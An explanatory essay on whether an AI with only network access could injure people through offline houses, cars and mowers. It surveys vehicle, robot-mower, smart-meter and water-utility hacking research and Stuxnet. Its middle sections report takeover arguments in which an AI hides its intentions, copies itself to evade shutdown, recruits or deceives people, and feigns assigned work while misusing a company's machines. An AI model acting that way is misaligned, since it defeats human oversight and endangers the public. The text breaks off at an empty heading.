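# Whether an AI with only network access could physically harm people through devices that are not connected to the internet

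## The argument that disconnected objects are safe from AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots are software that runs mostly in large data centres, and few of them control a robot or a vehicle. People worry that such a system could cause physical harm if it were *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, or *misused* by someone who means harm. In either case, the system would need some way to injure a person through a network connection. Some people doubt that it could injure them, because they have an ordinary boiler, ordinary locks, an old car and a lawnmower that starts with a cord, and nothing they own is online.

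The usual reply is that the house still needs electricity, gas and water, which companies supply using networked computers, and that people might do in person what software cannot. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different claims, since one is defending the claim that the objects are safe and the other is disputing that their owner is.

### The premises and three test cases

Step by step, the argument runs:

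1. Software can harm people physically only by commanding a machine.
2. It can command only machines that receive data.
3. My house, my lawnmower and my car receive none.
4. So an AI cannot harm me through them, and I am safe from it.

The three objects in the third premise make good test cases because they differ in what is inside them and in what they need from outside. In this example, the house has a dial thermostat, keyed locks and no smart appliances, the car is too old to have a modem, and the lawnmower runs on petrol. The mower contains no computer, while the car has several that manage the engine and brakes but exchange signals only with each other. Some cars and mowers are online without their owners knowing, but the example assumes for now that the owner has checked that these are not.

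### Terms

An AI with only *network access* can send and receive data, run code on remote computers, hold accounts and spend money online, but it has no body or robot of its own. A person confined to bed with a laptop is in roughly the same position. They can order groceries, hire a plumber and log in to a computer at work, but they cannot turn a tap. A *disconnected device* does not send or receive data over any network, though it may need other things to work. For example, a gas hob lit with a match is disconnected even though it needs a supply of gas.

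An *actuator* is the part of a machine that turns a signal into physical action, such as the valve that lets water into a washing machine or the motor that lifts a garage door. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds in its glossary that the control system behind an actuator may be a fixed mechanism, a piece of software, or "a human or other agent". In that sense, both a person pressing the button on the garage wall and a phone app that does the same job are controllers. The motor works the same way in both cases, but the link to the app exposes it to distant software.

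A *programmable logic controller* (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. The circuit board in a washing machine does similar work when it reads the water level, shuts the inlet valve and starts the drum. The PLCs that matter most to a household are usually outside the home, for instance at the pumping station that maintains its water pressure. PLCs are part of *operational technology*, the computers and networks that run physical processes, as distinct from office computers. NIST's glossary entry *operational technology* includes building management, fire control and door access systems among its examples, so the fob reader at the entrance to a block of flats counts.

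In *The World as a Robot*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) describes an internet with cameras and thermostats as its sensors, drones and autonomous cars as its actuators, and software that decides what to do. The classical definition of a robot is something that senses, thinks and acts, so Schneier concludes that people have been building "a world-sized robot without even realizing it". He adds that large language models upgraded its thinking part in 2023. The owner of the disconnected house can accept all of this and reply that the house is not part of the robot.

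An *air gap* is the absence of any network link between a system and the outside. For example, an old family computer with no Wi-Fi is air-gapped if people can only copy photographs to it with a memory stick. Definitions vary. The standard one requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data passes between them only by hand. In a 2022 discussion at the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of website security certificates agree on common rules, one proposal would have added "or wirelessly" to the first requirement, because a laptop on Wi-Fi has no physical connection either (quoted in Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*). TechTarget's *air gapping* also applies the term to "logical" air gaps, where two systems share a network and only encryption or access rules keep them apart. A guest Wi-Fi network at home is separated in this way, but it still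 has a network link, so it is not an air gap in the sense defined above.

A person can carry data across even a true air gap. The petrol mower has nothing that can receive the data, so it is more isolated than most computers called air-gapped.

The argument depends on the distinction between direct digital control and indirect physical harm. *Direct digital control* means making a device move, heat, open or stop by sending it commands, as when a phone app turns up the heating. *Indirect physical harm* is injury caused through something the attacker does not command. For example, the heating may fail because the electricity has gone off, or a caller posing as an engineer may persuade the resident to do something dangerous to the boiler.

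### A narrow conclusion and a broad one

The fourth line of the argument contains two conclusions. The narrow one is that no AI can exercise direct digital control over this house, this car or this mower. It follows from the second and third premises alone. The second is close to true by definition, because commands are data and a machine that receives no data receives no commands. If the owner has the facts right, the narrow conclusion holds against an AI of any ability. It is useful because it rules out attacks such as unlocking a keyed door by sending it a signal from another continent.

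The broad conclusion, that the owner is safe from physical harm, does not follow from the premises. One gap is in the words "through them". Harm can come through a house that no one controls, since a house with no heat in January can injure the people inside it although nobody has sent it a command. The other gap is in "I am safe". The third premise covers only three objects and leaves out the neighbour's car, the infusion pump at the hospital and the switchgear at the substation, any of which might receive data. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no machine outside the list can hurt the owner, which is hard to believe.

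### Garrett's version

Garrett makes a more careful version of the argument in an essay, and this version claims less. It holds that physical control requires equipment that is both networked and programmable, that people can cut the lines, and that they would lose a way of life by doing so, but not their lives.

The first part restates the first two premises above. The second part changes the third premise, so that people could disconnect equipment in an emergency, whereas in the simple version a careful householder has already done so. This improves the argument by extending the defence to equipment that is online today. The third part replaces "I am safe" with a limit on the damage. Garrett accepts that people could lose a great deal in an attack or in the response to it, but holds that they would survive.

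The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, by an academic at Bangor University, makes the first part of the argument from a different angle. It accepts that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but argues that this depends "in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control". "In large part" allows for control that nobody decided to give, such as control that an intruder takes.

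The second part has drawn the most replies, partly because it occurs to so many people. According to *Un-unpluggability*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one of the key questions UK Foreign Office officials put to a specialist was, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" *Can we just pull the plug?* answers no. It appears on the site If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They point out that switching off a phone does nothing to a model in a corporate data centre, and that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. They also expect a sufficiently capable system to hide its intentions until it had copies running elsewhere, on stolen computers or under the protection of a hostile state. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden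 Karnofsky concedes more, accepting that the possibility of a shutdown would hinder hostile AIs. Karnofsky still takes little comfort from it, since such systems might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or appear to be doing their assigned work while using a company's machines for something else.

All of these replies concern the computers on which the AI runs. Defenders can also disconnect the equipment that an attacker wants to control. An AI that has copied itself to a dozen countries cannot prevent a water company from pulling a network cable out of its own pumping station. The second part of Garrett's argument is much stronger if it means that cable, but it then depends on somebody noticing in time and on whether the pumps still work when staff run them by hand. The third part depends on the same things, because electricity and clean water are part of a way of life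 and also keep some people alive. The premises alone cannot establish how many people across a whole population would survive a failure of a given length.

### The objection that AI has no body

A related objection concerns the AI's lack of a body rather than the objects in people's homes. *Memetic Judo #2*, a LessWrong post subtitled "Incorporal Switches and Levers Compendium", reports that its author regularly hears people say they are not afraid of a misaligned AI as long as it has no body with which to inflict harm. The post also gives a fuller version, in which an AI confined to the internet has very limited options for affecting the real world and would probably not turn against humanity anyway while it relied on people to maintain its servers and power supply. That reliance might give the AI a motive not to cause harm, but it does not protect against a person who deliberately misuses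 the AI.

The post's short answer, which it credits to Karl von Wendt, is that a human dictator could not invade another country single-handed either. The longer answer is that software without a body could break into computers, copy itself, make or steal money, impersonate people, and find others to do physical work for it. Those helpers might not know they were working for an AI, or might believe it was on their side. Some might be acting under blackmail, and a few might want to do harm anyway. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, makes the same case by comparing AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It argues that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares add a small real example in which text from a language model led hundreds of people to turn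 up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, though drawing a crowd is far from causing an injury.

These replies are objections to the argument's first premise. If a person carries out a harmful act because an AI asked, paid, advised or deceived them, software has contributed to a physical injury without commanding any machine. This makes the premise false as a general statement, since people have always been able to harm others by giving instructions. The dictator comparison is weaker evidence than it seems of how often an AI could succeed. A dictator already has an army, a police force and a population that expects punishment for disobedience, while an AI with an internet account would have to acquire something equivalent from people who can ignore its messages.

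The list is also limited as evidence. The author assumes an AI that has at least expert human ability in programming, hacking, psychology, law, medicine and most other skills that need no hands, can copy itself quickly, and has a goal that most people would resist if they knew of it. The author does not assume superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level. The entries are possibilities that the author and acquaintances thought of, and the author answers doubts about any single entry by saying that the case does not need all of them to be realistic. That is a fair reply to someone who says that a bodiless AI has no options, but it is not enough to support the post's conclusion that any leak of such a system should count as a complete and permanent defeat unless it is contained at once. The author also leaves open whether a large model could run at all on a scattered network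 of hacked home computers, and asks readers to help settle the question.

The post gives too little weight to another objection, that humans can already do most of what is on the list and have not destroyed themselves. The author replies that both people who pursue one goal to extremes and people who want humanity extinct are rare, and that no human team combines so many skills with such speed and unity of purpose. Karnofsky estimates, on simplified assumptions, that the computing power used to train the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, and asks readers to imagine that many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Both answers concern threats to humanity as a whole, and tell a householder little about the risk at home except that lacking a body does not make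 an AI harmless.

### The reply from utilities

The most common short reply to the householder is that the disconnected house still gets its electricity, gas and water from companies whose equipment is on a network, and that the owner relies on other networked services, from hospitals to traffic signals. This reply does not assume that the AI has human helpers.

The reply is right on the main point of fact. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) reports that operational technology is used in all critical infrastructures, the systems on which a country's basic services depend. This technology was once isolated and had its own specialised hardware and communication methods. Operators have since adopted standard computers and network protocols to connect plants to business systems and to reach them remotely, and the result is "significantly less isolation". The guide's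 list of possible incidents includes altered commands or alarm thresholds that endanger life, interference with safety systems (the separate equipment that shuts down a process when it leaves safe limits), and false readings that lead operators to take the wrong action. The list shows that engineers take the danger seriously, but not how often such incidents happen or how many people they hurt.

The reply does not dispute the second and third premises. Suppose an attacker opens a circuit breaker at a substation and a house several miles away goes cold. The breaker received data, as the second premise requires, and the house received none, as the owner said. Whether the case refutes the first premise depends on what "commanding a machine" means. If it means commanding the machine that causes the injury, the premise is false, because the attacker commanded a breaker and the injury came from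 a cold house. If it means commanding any machine, the case does not refute the premise, but the argument's last step fails because the list of three possessions does not include breakers. Either way, the broad conclusion is unsupported, but the narrow one stands.

The broad conclusion may still be true even though it has lost its support. The owner may still be safe in practice if attackers cannot reach the breaker, if it closes again within the hour, or if the house stays warm enough in the meantime. The risk also differs considerably among the three test cases. With a can of petrol in the shed, the mower works as well during a blackout as before, and nobody is harmed if it will not start. The car runs until its tank is empty, though its driver may reach junctions where the traffic signals are out. The house is the most exposed because it needs its supplies day and night and people sleep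 in it.

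## What a missing internet connection does and does not prevent

The narrow conclusion, that no AI can command this house, this car or this mower, is only as good as the owner's knowledge of what is inside them. A remote command needs four things before it can move a machine:

- a receiver, such as a mobile modem, a Wi-Fi chip or a Bluetooth radio
- a processor that accepts the message and acts on it
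- an actuator
- energy, which the machine either stores in a battery or fuel tank or draws from a supply

An electric garage door that opens from a phone has all four, and the phone can no longer open it if the owner removes any one of them.

A keyed lock has no receiver or processor, and its only source of energy is the hand that turns the key. A petrol push mower has fuel and an engine, but it also lacks a receiver and processor, and the engine will not start until somebody pulls the cord. An AI with only network access therefore could not operate either one directly.

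The old car is closer to being remotely controllable than the padlock because it lacks only a receiver. In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues experimented on a 2009-model car through its diagnostic port, the socket under the dashboard that garages use. *Vehicle Security* (2018), a survey of such experiments, lists the engine, brakes and heating among the things they could control. The computers in a car of that generation generally do not check who sent a message on the car's internal network, because the designers assumed that only other parts of the car could send one. An owner who plugs a wireless device into the socket may therefore unknowingly supply the missing receiver.

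### Cars

Most new cars have a built-in mobile connection. I-Connect007, citing the analyst firm Berg Insight, puts the share at 83% in 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *connected car revenue gap* puts it at more than three-quarters for the same year. The share is highest in Europe, where new models must have eCall, a system that calls the emergency services after a crash. According to Highways News' *The number of connected cars with embedded OEM telematics systems*, 97% of new cars sold there in 2024 had a built-in connection, compared with about 93% in North America and 84% in China.

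People keep cars for many years, so the share on the road is much lower. Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* puts it at 20.5% worldwide in 2024, rising to 43% by 2030. Berg Insight's count is lower (338 million connected cars in 2025, against this forecast's 362 million in 2024), but on either count most cars in use have no modem, so the owner in the example is in the majority for now. Some older cars have also lost their connection without their owners doing anything, because American mobile companies closed their 3G services in 2022 and the modems in those cars could not use newer networks.

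An attacker can sometimes reach a car's brakes through its modem, although a modem alone is not enough. The best-known evidence is from July 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* reporter was driving it. They got in through the entertainment system, which had a mobile connection. The Verge reported that they could remotely disable the transmission and the brakes, and could turn the steering wheel when the car was in reverse. Miller called the flaw possibly "the kind of software bug most likely to kill someone". Nobody was hurt, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

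The Jeep's motor and software limited control of its steering. The motor could turn the wheel for automatic parking, but the car's computers normally refused such commands at speed. Miller and Valasek got round that restriction the following year, but only with a laptop plugged into the car. At a security conference in 2025, the Hungarian firm PCAutomotive took control of functions of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, including its steering, without a cable, according to newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025). The researchers had to be near the car to get in over Bluetooth, but could then keep their access from anywhere over its mobile connection.

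Both of those attacks depended on flaws in the vehicle, but a more recent one went through the carmaker's own computers. *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026) describes how Shah and fellow researcher Sam Curry tried in July 2026 to unlock any connected car from an unnamed manufacturer, knowing only its number plate. They targeted the system that checks customers' identities, because anyone who can pass as a customer can lock and unlock that customer's car, sound the horn and control the engine. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, which appears to cover the same research, reported that the flaws affected two carmakers in several regions and that the companies had since fixed them.

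This kind of access reaches more cars than the Jeep attack, covering every connected car of a brand at once, but gives less control over each one. The work consists of examining websites and servers, which suits an AI with only network access. The attacker gets only the functions that the owner's app offers, and carmakers do not put braking or steering at speed in the app. Opening a stranger's car makes theft easier, but causing a crash would take several more steps.

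A growing share of the flaws researchers find are in these outside systems. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) classified about 650 vulnerabilities and placed 321 of them, or 49.5%, outside the vehicle. Of those, 245 were in cloud platforms, and most of the rest were in phone apps. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a separate study of 413 flaws reported between 2022 and 2024, which found the same shift away from the car's own computers. These counts cover only reported flaws, so they partly reflect where researchers looked, and they do not measure attacks. Still, with so many flaws outside the vehicle, the owner of a connected car cannot make it safe by looking after the car alone.

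An owner may also wrongly believe that their car is disconnected. Since 2017, dealers in southern California have fitted many cars with an anti-theft device under the dashboard that a phone app controls over Bluetooth. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that at least 2.2 million cars have one with a serious flaw, and that the device stays active even if the buyer declined to pay for it. An attacker could unlock the doors or stop a parked car from starting, but could not stall a running one. The manufacturer released a fix in July 2026, but owners have to install it through the app, and many do not know they have the device. The attack works from about five yards away, so an AI on a distant server would need to control a radio within that range, perhaps in a hacked phone inside the car.

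Owners also add receivers themselves. Drivers plug wireless adaptors into the diagnostic port to monitor the engine or get cheaper insurance. Cars sold in the United States have had a standard port since the 1996 model year, long before most had modems. *Review of the Security of Backward-Compatible Automotive Inter-ECU Communication* (2019) describes tests that found several vulnerabilities in each of 77 of these wireless adaptors. *Vehicle Security* describes an attack on a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, through an add-on that let the driver check the car's battery level and location remotely. The researchers could control the throttle, change the car's speed and move it forwards and backwards.

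### Houses

The electricity meter is the receiver that a householder with no smart appliances is most likely to overlook. Householders seldom own their meter and may not have chosen it. Many smart meters contain a switch that lets the supplier cut off the power remotely, for example when a customer has moved out or stopped paying. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria (2010), in *Who Controls the Off Switch?*, warned that an attacker who took over a supplier's systems could use those switches to cut off a large number of homes at once.

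A house with one of these meters does not meet the definition of a disconnected house, even if everything on the householder's side of the meter is offline. But the meter's switch can only turn the house's power supply on or off. It cannot turn on the oven or unlock the door, so any injury would come from the loss of power, as in an ordinary power cut.

An older house can also have a receiver for remote commands. From the 1980s, British electricity companies switched storage heaters and hot-water tanks on and off with a signal carried on BBC Radio 4's long-wave broadcast. Hundreds of thousands of households had heating controlled this way, and the industry began to close the service only in June 2025. An attacker would have needed access to the transmitter or the control centre behind it, rather than an internet connection to the house.

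An attacker can do more with connected heating controls than with a meter, because the controls can turn the heat on or off. The clearest evidence of misuse involves people who already had the password. In 2018 Nellie Bowles reported in *The New York Times* that abusers were using thermostats, locks and lights to harass current and former partners from a distance. Someone without the password has to find a flaw first. In 2016 Andrew Tierney and Ken Munro, of the security company Pen Test Partners, showed that they could lock an owner out of a connected thermostat and demand a ransom, but they first had to get a file onto the thermostat's memory card.

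An attacker can also stop a heating system without sending it any instructions. In November 2016, a flood of internet traffic overwhelmed the computers that ran the heating in two apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, Finland. The computers kept restarting, and the heating stayed off while they did. The computers' ability to receive internet traffic was enough to create the danger.

A solar inverter converts the output of solar panels into mains electricity. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, noted that the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had warned in July 2026 of serious flaws in Hoymiles inverters, and that Hoymiles had issued updates by the end of August. Switching off one inverter does little to the house beneath it, but many inverters or appliances switching together could disturb the grid.

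None of these reports of meters, heating controls and inverters involves a physical injury. A dial thermostat and a keyed lock have none of these flaws, and a householder who wants to keep that protection mainly needs to find out what kind of meter they have.

### Robot mowers

The mower shows the contrast between old and new most sharply, because a connected mower has blades and moves by itself. In May 2026, a reporter at The Verge lay down on a lawn in California to find out what a stranger could do with one. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister describes how the researcher Andreas Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away in Germany, drove a 200-pound Yarbo mower onto the reporter's chest and then off again. The blades were not spinning, and the mower approached in reverse so that its treads would arrive first.

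The test showed that someone on another continent could drive the mower into a person and that nothing on board stopped it. Makris also said that an attacker could cancel the emergency stop after someone had pressed it and could reprogram the mower to start its blades. The reporter did not test either claim. A later advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), warned more cautiously that an attacker could "potentially send operational commands to the robot fleet".

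The flaw was common to the whole range of mowers, so access to one gave access to the others, and Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of them. Owners could do little about it. Information Age's *hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* reports that every mower had the same master password, and that if an owner changed it, the next update changed it back. The owner of the mower in the test, a retired network architect, had put it on a separate guest network, but Makris took it over anyway. The guest network may have protected the other computers in the house, but the mower was still connected to the manufacturer.

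Makris found that every Yarbo robot came with a remote access channel that its owner could not disable. Yarbo at first told Makris that its robots were secure. It then acknowledged problems, which it blamed on "historical design choices", and began to fix them. The company told Hollister that it was working on a way for customers to approve and revoke remote access.

*Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, September 2026) reports that researchers found 14 flaws in the online services of Mammotion, which, like Yarbo, makes robot mowers. Some of the flaws let an outsider take control of a machine, and about 337,000 customer accounts were exposed. These are researchers' findings rather than attacks on the public, but using network access to control a moving machine that can injure somebody is better documented for mowers than for anything in the house.

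### Reaching a machine that has no link

Some machines, such as an old car, a boiler with a circuit board or a simple robot mower, have a processor, an actuator and a source of energy but no receiver, so nobody can send them a command from a distance. They may still accept new software when somebody services or updates them, and the equipment that delivers it is often online.

In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Stephen Checkoway and colleagues tested ways to attack an ordinary family car. One was through the device that mechanics use to connect a garage computer to a car's diagnostic port. According to *Review of the Security of Backward-Compatible Automotive Inter-ECU Communication*, they found that an attacker could take over this device and install software that would send prepared commands to every car a mechanic connected to it. The software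 could also spread to other such devices on the garage's network, so it might reach hundreds of cars at a large dealership.

The team also found that a specially made compact disc could rewrite the software of the car's media player, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017). The player shared a network with the car's other computers, so whoever controlled it could send them messages. Checkoway and colleagues also got in over Bluetooth and the mobile network, and *Vehicle Security* describes the result as complete control over the car's systems. The details apply to one model, and the disc might not have worked on a car with a simpler stereo. But nearly every car made in the last 25 years has a diagnostic port, and garages connect equipment to it even when the car has no modem.

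Updates can also arrive on ordinary media. When Fiat Chrysler fixed the Jeep flaw, it mailed owners USB sticks so that they could update their cars. The manufacturer's own storage can also be a weak point. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-1612* (2026), a notice from Poland's computer emergency team, reports that AL-KO's program for updating its Robolinho robot mower contained keys to the company's online storage. Anyone who extracted the keys could read at least some of the files there. AL-KO did not respond to the warning. The notice does not establish that an outsider could have altered an update.

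Attackers can also get in through contractors. Kaspersky's *grand theft telematics* describes an audit in which the security company's researchers started from a contractor's public web application and reached the contractor's records. There they found a file of scrambled passwords for one of the servers that exchange data with a carmaker's vehicles. They had not yet faced the carmaker's own defences.

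Servicing is a much worse route for an attacker than a live connection. The attacker has to wait for a mechanic or an owner to carry the code to the machine. If the machine has no transmitter or receiver, the attacker then can't find out that a child has stepped in front of the car, for example, or send new instructions. The attacker therefore has to decide beforehand what will trigger the code and what it will do, usually without a copy of the machine to test it on. This makes servicing an unlikely way to injure someone through one particular householder's 2004 hatchback. It makes more sense against many identical machines, or against a single machine that is worth years of preparation.

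### Stuxnet

The best-known target of that second kind was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, reached the plant even though its control computers reportedly had no link to the internet. It could spread on USB sticks and across local networks. The security company Symantec traced the recorded infections to five organisations in Iran, and analysts have suspected that contractors then unknowingly carried it into the plant.

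Natanz had thousands of centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it very fast, and PLCs that controlled the equipment around them. Stuxnet ran the motors far above their normal speed in some periods and far below it in others, while operators' screens kept showing normal readings. The plant already had the processors, actuators and power supply that the attack needed, and people carried in the code.

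Analysts disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a 2010 report by David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, argues that Stuxnet could plausibly explain why Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. However, centrifuges of that model often broke anyway. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted only to problems with a limited number of them.

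Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of serious damage circumstantial and pointed out that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the Stuxnet attack. Ralph Langner (2013), who had analysed the code, thought the attackers limited the damage on purpose. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, he argued that they could have destroyed far more centrifuges at once, but chose to wear them out slowly so that the Iranians would blame their own engineering.

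Barzashka's case is a good reason not to quote 1,000 centrifuges as a fact. It casts less doubt on whether code can reach a disconnected machine and cause trouble, because it disputes the amount of damage and the delay to Iran's programme, and Iran itself acknowledged that the code had got in and caused trouble. The more useful limit is that Stuxnet was written for one arrangement of equipment, which its makers, identified in most accounts as the American and Israeli governments, knew in detail. It infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but Natanz is the only site where anyone has identified damage to machinery. An AI might do that sort of engineering faster, but it would still need details of the equipment and somebody to carry the code to it.

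### Signals that cross an air gap

Newspapers regularly report that researchers have sent data across an air gap using sound, light, heat or radio. Much of this work comes from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In AirHopper (2014), they made a computer's display cable emit radio signals that a nearby phone could pick up. In BitWhisper (2015), two computers side by side exchanged about eight bits an hour by warming each other and reading their own temperature sensors.

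These experiments start with malicious code already on the isolated computer, and most of them test ways to get stolen data out. BitWhisper could also carry commands in, but only because the researchers had installed a program on the receiving computer that read small changes in temperature as a message. A clean computer in the same place would sense the heat and just turn up its fan, because it has no program that treats the signal as an instruction. An attacker could therefore use these methods to communicate with code that got in by some other route.

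Eavesdropping works even on machines that are not infected with malware. Wim van Eck showed in 1985 that a receiver outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its stray radio emissions. This gives an attacker information about a device but no control over it.

A device that acts automatically on its sensor readings is an exception. In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Denis Foo Kune and colleagues used radio interference in a laboratory to put false readings into the sensors of heart implants, and the implants changed their behaviour with no malicious code on them. The transmitter had to be close by. An AI with only network access would have to find a suitable transmitter that was online and near enough to a device with a sensor that responds to it. The cord-started mower and the keyed lock have no such sensor.

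### The house, the car and the mower by type

A house needs several rows in the table because it contains many devices, and having a smart meter does not make the house's locks controllable. "Only through servicing" means that somebody would have to bring the code or an altered part to the machine, and the machine would have to accept it. The dates are approximate. Any device moves to "possible" when someone, including an owner who has been tricked, adds a receiver that can pass commands to it.

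| Object | Type and usual age | Direct digital control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Keyed locks, dial thermostat and mechanical meter, of any age | Impossible | No receiver and no processor |
| House | Boiler or heating timer with a circuit board but no wireless or network link, mostly since the 1980s | Only through servicing | An engineer would have to reprogram or replace the board |
| House | Smart meter, connected thermostat or smart lock, mostly since 2010 | Possible | The meter can only switch the supply, while the others can change the heating or open a door |
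| Car | No electronic controls, mostly before the 1980s | Impossible | No processor to act on a message |
| Car | Computers but no modem, Bluetooth or plug-in adaptor, mostly from the 1980s to the 2010s | Only through servicing | Garage tools, and in some models discs or USB sticks, can carry code in |
| Car | Built-in modem, as in most new cars, or a wireless add-on in a car of any age that accepts one | Possible | Often limited to locks, horn and engine, but researchers have reached brakes and steering |
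| Mower | Petrol push mower with a cord, of any age | Impossible | No receiver and no processor |
| Mower | Robot with no wireless link, mostly older models | Only through servicing | Updates may come from a computer that is online |
| Mower | Robot that works with a phone app, mostly recent models | Possible | Makris drove one onto a person from another continent |

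## How utilities are controlled over networks and how they have been attacked

A remote attacker has nothing to control in a house with keyed locks and a dial thermostat, but may be able to control the pumps, circuit breakers and boilers that supply it, because the companies that own them usually run them over a network. Water is the easiest supply to trace from end to end because its equipment is simple and works slowly.

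### One control loop

Many towns keep drinking water in a tower. The height of the water creates the pressure in the pipes, so taps keep running while the pumps are off, and the pumps only need to top up the tank from time to time. Take a tank eight metres deep, in which the utility wants between five and seven metres of water. The equipment works like this:

1. A level sensor at the bottom of the tank measures the pressure of the water above it and sends out a matching electrical signal.
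2. A PLC reads the signal several times a second and converts it to a depth, say 4.9 metres.
3. The PLC's program compares that depth with two stored numbers, called set points. It starts the pump below five metres and stops it at seven, so at 4.9 metres it switches the pump on.
4. The pump, which may be at a well some distance away, pushes water up into the tank until the reading reaches seven metres.
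5. A screen in the utility's office shows the level, the state of the pump and any alarms, all of which come from the PLC. An operator can use it to change a set point or start the pump.
6. A remote link, often a mobile modem, lets an operator or a contractor do the same things from somewhere else, and sometimes lets them replace the PLC's program.

The first four steps can usually keep working without the last two. A PLC that loses contact with the office normally keeps following its program, so a broken link alone does not stop the water. The exception is a site where the tower and the pump are miles apart and the level reading travels over the same link.

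If someone feeds the PLC a false reading of seven metres while the tank is emptying, the PLC leaves the pump off. The operator's screen also shows seven metres, because it gets its reading from the PLC, so the first sign of trouble may be a resident phoning about low water pressure. A false low reading keeps the pump running until the tank overflows.

An altered set point is easier to notice. If someone raises the stop level from seven metres to nine, the pump never stops, but the screen shows both the rising water and the unusual setting. Something similar seems to have happened in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, when a water tank overflowed for at least half an hour before staff switched to manual operation. A pro-Russian group posted a video of itself changing settings on the town's control screens.

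The best-known case of a changed set point may not have been an attack. In February 2021, an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye jump to about a hundred times its normal value and immediately changed it back. The plant adds lye to make the water less acidic. Officials announced that a hacker had tried to poison the town, but the FBI later could not confirm that anyone had broken into the system, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake.

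Changing the program is the most serious of these alterations because the program controls both the pump and the information the operator receives about it. The FBI, CISA and other agencies describe a real case in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published in April and updated in July. At one American site, attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The advisory also reports changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning the operators. It does not identify the site or report that anyone was hurt there.

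Attackers can also lock the operator out, as they mostly did in July 2026, when they changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers at American water utilities. Staff could no longer see the equipment and in some cases could not control it. According to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the damage depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. In the tower example, a utility that lost the controller that only reports the level would have to send someone to check the tank, but if it lost the one that starts the pump, the town would have only the water left in the tank.

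### Why utilities connect their equipment

A small utility may have several wells, a water tower and a number of pumping stations, with very few people to look after them. Cavendish, Vermont, for example, has only two water and wastewater operators (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Without a remote link, operators in that position have to drive to each site to read the gauges, and a pump that fails during the night may stay off until morning.

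Electricity companies have even more unstaffed sites. Wind and solar farms feed power into the grid through substations. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* notes that these substations typically have no staff and that companies manage them remotely. Sending an engineer for each adjustment would be slow and expensive.

Many utilities buy their controls from a specialist contractor, which may install a modem so that it can fix faults without a visit. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned utilities in July 2026 that such modems may be missing from their records, MeriTalk reported. A plant manager can therefore be wrong about whether the plant is online. Contractors also tend to reuse designs. The FBI and EPA found that outside firms had provided similar network arrangements at several of the utilities that attackers reached, which may have let the attackers use the same method at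 more than one of them.

Some operators have decided against connecting their systems. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had deliberately kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. Part of the difficulty, according to Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, is that the manufacturer has to approve each fix for a controller, the plant may have to shut down while staff install it, and some old equipment has no fix.

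Gus Serino, a control systems consultant and former water engineer, is more optimistic about the cost. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that fixing these systems takes little effort or expense and would remove most of the easy targets, though not all of the risk. Both views can be right, because taking a controller off the open internet is cheap but keeping a permanent remote link secure for twenty years is expensive. American water utilities have had little outside pressure to do either, because the EPA withdrew a cybersecurity rule for them after Arkansas and other states sued. Attackers hit an Arkansas water utility in July 2026.

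### How much equipment is exposed

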